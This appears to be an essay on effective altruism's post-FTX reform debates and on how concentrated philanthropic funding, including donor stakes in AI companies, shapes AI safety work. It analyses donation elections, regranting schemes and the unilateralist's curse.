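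ConcernedEAs had complained that leaders rejected even small experiments with little explanation, so they asked Moskovitz what would change his mind. He said he would want the chosen grants to look better in advance than Open Philanthropy's own. He would not promise large sums beforehand, and he asked why they needed his approval for an experiment meant to start small. He said they could raise the money from other EA donors, and Open Philanthropy might support the fund if the grants looked good. His answer was reasonable, but anonymous authors with insecure incomes would have found it hard to act on.

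### Giving power to people who disagree

Buck Shlegeris, then the chief technology officer of an AI alignment organisation, wrote that nobody with the power to carry out the reforms had chosen to do so, and he thought this was because most of the reforms weren't very good. He said that EA organisations are trying to do good and do not see themselves as carrying out the community's wishes. He argued that the essay asked powerful people to give resources to people who disagreed with them, which might make an echo chamber less likely, but the recipients might spend the money badly. He added that Open Philanthropy could also reduce its echo chamber by giving half its money to a randomly chosen Frenchman, which he thought would be a terrible idea.

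The comparison is unfair to the panels, whose members would know EA well and have experts to advise them. But it does identify a gap in the essay's argument. "Doing EA Better" needed to show that a panel would correct more mistakes than it made, and it mostly showed that the existing system could make mistakes.

Several people objected to Shlegeris's reply. One wrote that whatever EA's leaders had already considered was "completely opaque to us", more because private conversations are opaque by nature than because of deliberate secrecy. Others asked why leaders had not published their reasoning if they had thought about these questions for years. Shlegeris conceded that it might have been bad to dismiss the arguments without explaining why. His critics were right, and their point supports a more modest reform than voting. If a funder published its reasons for refusing a proposal, outsiders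 could find errors in those reasons, and the funder would keep control of its money.

### What EA tried

The closest thing to an official response to the calls for reform was a 2023 project by Julia Wise of CEA, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy. They first called it a task force, but their *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023) explains that they dropped the name because it gave people the wrong impression. According to Wise's summary of the project (2023), it took about two person-months, most of them hers. She interviewed about 20 people in six countries and catalogued nearly all the Forum's posts and comments on reform from the previous year.

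The project's three members found few clear improvements. Thoughtful people disagreed about many of the ideas, which some supported and others thought could do harm. A wider range of funders seemed more clearly good but harder to bring about. The project produced advice for boards, conflict-of-interest policies for grantmakers and a guide to whistleblowing, but organisations were free to ignore them. Two of the members worked for institutions that ConcernedEAs wanted to make accountable, which may have made radical proposals less likely. But Gooen, the third member, often argued for more centralisation, while Wise, who worked for one of those institutions, leaned the other way.

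Since 2023, the EA Forum has held a yearly donation election, in which users pay into a fund and vote on which charities receive the money.

| Year | Voters | Voting method | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | Points, with the lowest candidate eliminated each round | Rethink Priorities, Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities, Animal Welfare Fund |
| 2024 | 485 | Ranked choice | Rethink Priorities, Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project |
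| 2025 | 314 | Ranked choice | Animal Welfare Fund, Shrimp Welfare Project, Against Malaria Foundation |

The 2023 fund came to $34,856. In 2025, *Donation election 2025 winners* (2025) reported 44 donors and awards of $6,693.75, $4,259.66 and $4,259.66, about $15,213 in all. *2024 donation election results* (2024) recorded the highest turnout. The organisers handled the membership problem by admitting only people who already had a Forum account. *Giving season 2025 announcement* (2025) explained that this stopped anyone from opening new accounts to get extra votes. This safeguard is adequate for a fund of about $15,000 but would not be adequate for $10 billion.

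The results bear on Halstead's prediction, though he feared a much larger and more open electorate. He was wrong about animals, at least for these voters, since an animal charity or fund won every year. He was closer to right about existential risk, because no fund devoted to it won, though the voting rules contributed a lot to that result. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received 10 per cent of the initial points, second only to Rethink Priorities, and was the last candidate eliminated. It got nothing because only the top three received money. A proportional system would have given it more than $3,000.

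Voters also handed some of the decisions back to experts. The Animal Welfare Fund, which won all three times, is part of EA Funds, and its professional grantmakers choose where the money goes. Discussion also seems to have had some influence. In 2023, 32 per cent of voters said the Forum's activities that season had changed their donation priorities, though only 16 people said the change was more than slight.

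The idea of electing leaders has not gone beyond discussion. In April 2025 a Forum user, Joseph Chu, ran a poll on it. *Debate Poll* (2025) suggested either a separate Society of Effective Altruists or elected seats on CEA's board or executive. Voters might pay a fee, or qualify through karma or work for an EA organisation, but who could vote, the question that had stopped Moskovitz, was still unsettled. One commenter described Swedish groups whose members pay a fee and travel to an annual meeting to vote, and had noticed that the people elected as community contacts often had little experience. The next month, *Community polls for the community* made a more modest suggestion, that Forum users might elect some independent members to attend an invitation-only gathering.

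EA has adopted only mild versions of the main proposals about power. Grantmakers have model policies on conflicts of interest, and members can vote on how to spend sums that are tiny by Open Philanthropy's standards. Moskovitz turned down collective control of his money. The three-year deadline for splitting up the large funders passed in January 2026. At that point, Coefficient Giving was still a single organisation and EA Funds was merging with CEA.

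It is hard to attribute even the mild changes to ConcernedEAs. Wise traced the reform project to the general push for change after FTX collapsed. Her catalogue of Forum posts would have included the essay, but among many others. Cremer had already proposed collective funding, and other people were working on reform independently. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform*, for example, set out a plan to pay for detailed, community-led proposals, and most of it was written before the essay came out. The essay did start an argument in which EA's largest donor publicly explained why he would not give up control.

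## What concentrated funding means for AI safety

ConcernedEAs thought concentrated funding was most dangerous in work on existential risk. According to *Doing EA Better*, AI and engineered pandemics dominated Open Philanthropy's spending on global catastrophes, with AI receiving far more. A small group of people with very similar views had set these priorities, and researchers who saw the dangers differently had few other places to apply for funding. Several of the group's members worked on AI risk themselves and did not dismiss it, but ConcernedEAs doubted that anyone knew enough to justify giving it so large a share of the money.

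### Robustness and expected value

EA funders usually look for the grants with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. ConcernedEAs thought this worked well for malaria but not for extinction, where nobody can check the estimates. They therefore wanted funders to prefer robust choices, which still do nearly as well as the best ones if the estimates are wrong or circumstances change. Water planners in the Colorado River Basin and the Netherlands already do this by testing plans against many possible futures instead of picking the best plan for the most likely one.

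A robust funder would support a wider range of work, including work on how societies withstand and recover from disasters of any kind. It would also choose grants by several methods and compare the results.

ConcernedEAs also argued that funders should not put most of their money into one or two speculative causes. This is less convincing, because spreading money across risks does not protect anyone from the largest one. If AI carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction and pandemics 1 per cent, removing the pandemic risk entirely would help about as much as cutting the AI risk by a tenth. ConcernedEAs would answer that nobody should trust those two percentages, and they may be right. But a funder who distrusts them still has to decide how much to spend on each risk, and robustness alone doesn't determine the split.

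The two approaches also overlap. The first ten researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the thousandth on a popular one, so a funder who cared only about expected value would diversify too. MacAskill makes a related argument in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* for spreading money and people over more areas, including other problems that very advanced AI would create, because AI safety already has fellowships that train newcomers and many of these areas have almost none.

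### Technology fortunes and the case for stopping

ConcernedEAs also worried that donors' interests might shape strategy. They found it suspicious that EA's priorities so closely matched the tastes of its donors who had grown rich from technology. EA favoured technical solutions and gave little or no support to banning projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. They conceded in a footnote that the reluctance to slow AI down had recently begun to change.

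Halstead replied that longtermists wanted more money for slowing AI progress, slowing dangerous virology and preventing major wars. He could not see how any of this would benefit technology founders in particular, and added that most billionaires had shown no interest in EA. He did agree that rich people had too much say over what EA did, and gave FTX's sudden move into politics as an example.

Events support Halstead to some extent. Money made in technology can evidently fund a campaign against the industry's plans. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose largest donor was the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

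But some donors have a more specific interest than Halstead considered. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bankman-Fried's business later bought $500 million of non-voting shares in the company. A ban on frontier AI would reduce the value of such investments. Tallinn has argued that Anthropic would have raised as much without him, but he accepts that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. None of this shows that an investment changed a grant, but if these donors' grantmakers decide against funding a campaign to stop AI, outsiders cannot easily tell whether they thought it would fail or did not want it to succeed.

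### One funder or four

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of funders matters, and why it matters less if they think alike. Suppose each funder rejects 60 per cent of good projects and accepts 10 per cent of harmful ones. Applicants can approach every funder and need only one acceptance.

| Funders | Good projects that nobody funds | Harmful projects that somebody funds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 10% |
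| Four, judging independently | 13% | 34% |
| Four, always agreeing | 60% | 10% |

If four funders each have a 60 per cent chance of rejecting a good project and decide independently, all four will reject about 13 per cent of good projects (0.6⁴). If they always make the same decision on half of all applications and judge the rest independently, that rises to about 36 per cent.

For practical reasons, different funders are likely to find different projects. *Evaluating charities is more like evaluating startups than evaluating bridge-builders* points out that a career academic may recognise a good researcher but overlook a good entrepreneur. Large funders often have no time for small grants, and applicants outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area find it harder to get money.

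The last column of the table illustrates the unilateralist's curse, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes. If several well-meaning people can each start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. If *N* people each have a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For four people and a 10 per cent error rate, this is 34 per cent. Random errors are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

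Whether four funders are better than one depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. In the example, moving from one funder to four independent ones raises the share of good projects that get funded by 47 percentage points and the share of harmful ones by 24. If applicants propose equal numbers of both, four funders are better unless a harmful project does nearly twice as much damage as a good project does good. If only one proposal in ten is harmful, the damage would have to be about 17 times the good. The calculation assumes that the funders have enough money for every project they want to fund.

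AI safety could plausibly exceed either figure. A project meant to make AI safer might speed up its development, and people in the field often disagree about whether a project helps or hurts. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* noted that EA donors had supported both a charity that became a commercial AI developer and lobbyists who wanted to pause AI. The commenter thought it very unlikely that both donations were good, and possible that both were mistakes.

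Yet a single cautious philanthropist cannot prevent much harm if investors will pay for the same project. If the example also included ten investors, each with the same 10 per cent error rate, the chance that someone funds a harmful project would be 69 per cent with one philanthropic funder and 77 per cent with four, a much smaller difference than without the investors. The curse is therefore a better argument for centralising grants to projects that only philanthropists would fund, such as political campaigns, than for centralising grants to projects with commercial uses.

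Experience at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) offers evidence both for and against concentrated funding. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, one of its managers describes investigating rumours about promising applicants and sometimes finding evidence of faked data or plagiarism. In another case the manager had milder worries, but a different grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. The manager later became reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true, and concluded that too much caution can do harm.

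Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position should share what they know, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, where estimates of a project's value are typically off by 1, two people should each act only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and four people only if it is at least about 1. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that such rules would also have stopped valuable acts of independence, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

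Sharing information between funders is the easier remedy, and it would have helped with the applicants who faked data. But it also helps one grantmaker's bad opinion of a critic spread to all the others, as ConcernedEAs feared. Funders could limit this by sharing only evidence of misconduct, not their views on an applicant's ideas.

### The Future Fund's regrantors

The FTX Future Fund tried to have many people decide independently how to spend one fortune. *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program* describes a plan to give part-time grantmakers budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. Grantmakers were to find projects themselves, and the fund's staff would check their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The fund wanted grantmakers who knew of opportunities it would miss, and it leaned towards people without easy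 access to money. It was less likely to approve grants to organisations that EA funders already supported.

The programme began with about 20 regrantors and soon had more than 100. By June 2022 the fund had made these grants and investments:

| Who found the project | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
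| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

Regrantors made nearly two-thirds of the grants but controlled less than a quarter of the money. In AI, they made about four-fifths of the grants and controlled half of the money. Staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours, which suggests the review was light.

*Doing EA Better* praised the scheme but said it should have gone further, because the fund chose the regrantors, most of them shared EA's usual views, and staff could still refuse a grant. The fund also kept the list of regrantors private, which protected them from flattery and lobbying but prevented people outside their social circles from approaching them. In the terms of the worked example, the fund had more than 100 judges, but nobody outside it could tell how independent they were.

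They also all depended on the same money. When FTX collapsed, the Future Fund's staff resigned together. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that some recipients were left without funding and others feared having to pay money back.

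Many of them then had to turn to Open Philanthropy, which the Future Fund had briefly made less dominant. Open Philanthropy paused most of its longtermist grantmaking while it reconsidered its plans, though it kept its existing promises and still made urgent grants. It also invited applications from stranded grantees in its focus areas and said it would judge them by its usual standard. The offer was reasonable, but projects that regrantors had backed because Open Philanthropy would have missed them now needed its approval.

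### Good Ventures narrows its giving

A donor can also withdraw without going bankrupt. In June 2024 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. People in EA soon identified some of them, including research on whether digital minds could have moral status and parts of the rationalist community, a movement closely linked to EA and AI safety. Moskovitz explained in the comments that each extra area took up his attention and gave critics more to attack.

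Good Ventures continued to support most AI safety work, so the field as a whole lost little, but the decision was serious for some grantees. Lightcone Infrastructure lost Good Ventures' support and appealed to the public for money later that year. It runs LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate on AI risk takes place.

The donors made the decision, and Open Philanthropy could no longer make grants in those areas on their behalf, even if its staff thought the work was excellent. Better grantmaking procedures, or a panel of EA members advising the staff, would not have changed that. Only another donor could have funded the work, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to look for more donors.

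### New money in 2025 and 2026

AI safety has more sources of money than it did in 2023, though the old ones remain large. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research on AI safety in a single call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, gave about $34 million in its 2025 round, most of it for AI. The British government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from several backers. By February 2026 the project had grown to £27 million, about as much as Open Philanthropy, an established funder, had offered in that one call. These sums cover different periods and kinds of work, so they can't be used to calculate each funder's share of the total.

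The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most unusual method. Several evaluators estimate how much good each successive dollar would do at every applicant. Software then simulates how each evaluator would divide the money, and the donor decides how much influence each evaluator gets. The process is designed to favour projects that one evaluator loves over projects that all of them mildly like. This makes the fund work like several separate funders, although the donor still chooses the evaluators. It funds more unusual projects as a result, but it also runs a greater risk from the unilateralist's curse.

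Government money doesn't depend on a philanthropist's fortune, but it is often slow to arrive. A commenter on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* thought that even a two-month wait at the LTFF was almost certainly shorter than the wait for most academic grants. The Alignment Project also isn't wholly separate from the companies whose technology it studies, since Anthropic and OpenAI are among its backers.

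The largest change may come from Anthropic's staff. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025), a Forum user noted that many people in AI knew EA well and intended to give to its causes, and that Anthropic might soon sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since filed to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars.

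jenn was reminded of early 2022, when FTX's money was making EA rich. People boasted online of getting grants by pretending to care about EA's causes, and Forum users were beginning to discuss the problem when FTX collapsed and the discussion stopped. A sudden increase in money can thus make funders worse at choosing, even if it comes from many people.

Hundreds of new donors could still bring much more independent judgement than one foundation, but how much will depend on the question. Two Anthropic engineers might disagree completely about which university laboratory does the best safety research, and an applicant rejected by one could try the other. They are much less likely to disagree about whether a company like Anthropic should exist. People who think nobody should build frontier AI seldom work there, and employees hold shares that would lose value if a government banned building it.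 On that question, 500 donors could resemble the four funders in the table who always agree.

Selling the shares would remove the financial interest but not the shared outlook. Donors who are short of time may also give their money to the same few advisers, so applicants would again face few judges. Anthropic's donors could avoid some of this by giving part of their money to evaluators with no stake in any AI company and letting them fund Anthropic's critics. Otherwise, organisations that campaign against the company will need other donors.

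### Strategy among a few like-minded people

A 2023 survey gives some idea of how much EA's leaders agreed with one another. The organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for people who run EA's central institutions, questioned 45 invitees and received 41 replies. *Key EA decision-makers on the future of EA* reports that respondents on average wanted 47 per cent of EA's resources to go to reducing existential risk from AI. Pandemics got 12 per cent and all other existential risks 7 per cent.

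The respondents also rated how much their organisations ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. This is good evidence for ConcernedEAs' claim about influence, because it comes from the people who supposedly had the power. The ratings don't show why the organisations deferred, and some may have needed the money while others may have trusted Open Philanthropy's research. The invitees also included Berger and other Open Philanthropy staff.

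Answers on AI's share varied around the average with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so it was common to want as little as 30 per cent or as much as 65. The organisers warned that people had answered quickly and were not experts on dividing resources between causes. The group agreed fairly strongly, at 5.7 out of 7, that the AI safety field should include many more people who are not into EA.

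Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the AI safety community tends to seek power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a great deal of money, places people in governments and companies, and prefers to give jobs and grants to those who share its concerns. Ngo accepted that every advocacy group does some of this, but he thought the AI safety community did more because its members care so much about effectiveness and feel so much urgency. Because other people notice and resist, he wanted the community to work harder at being legitimate in outsiders' eyes, for example by informing the public, and to focus on competence rather than agreement when choosing people.

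The resistance has come. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by EA billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. This is a poor explanation, because people have many reasons of their own to distrust AI, including fears for their jobs and privacy. But Sacks could name the donors easily because there were so few, and a field with thousands of funders would have been harder to portray as a plot.

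Turning to the public also carries risks, as Richard Ngo has warned. In the discussion on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, one commenter agreed that public advocacy could backfire but thought that Ngo's examples relied on exaggerated framing and that the same argument would work equally well in reverse. The commenter also praised another user for pointing out a conflict of interest, because some people in EA would hesitate to do so publicly for fear of looking like troublemakers.

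AI has meanwhile advanced faster than most people predicted. This counts in favour of the funders who prioritised AI when ConcernedEAs thought they were overrating it. Those funders were right that AI would soon matter a great deal.

Their record on that question is much less informative about whether to support a ban, work inside AI companies or try to persuade the public, the choices now in dispute. Faster progress also makes concentrated power more useful, because a few funders who agree can move money in weeks, and more dangerous, because others have less time to show them if they have chosen the wrong strategy.
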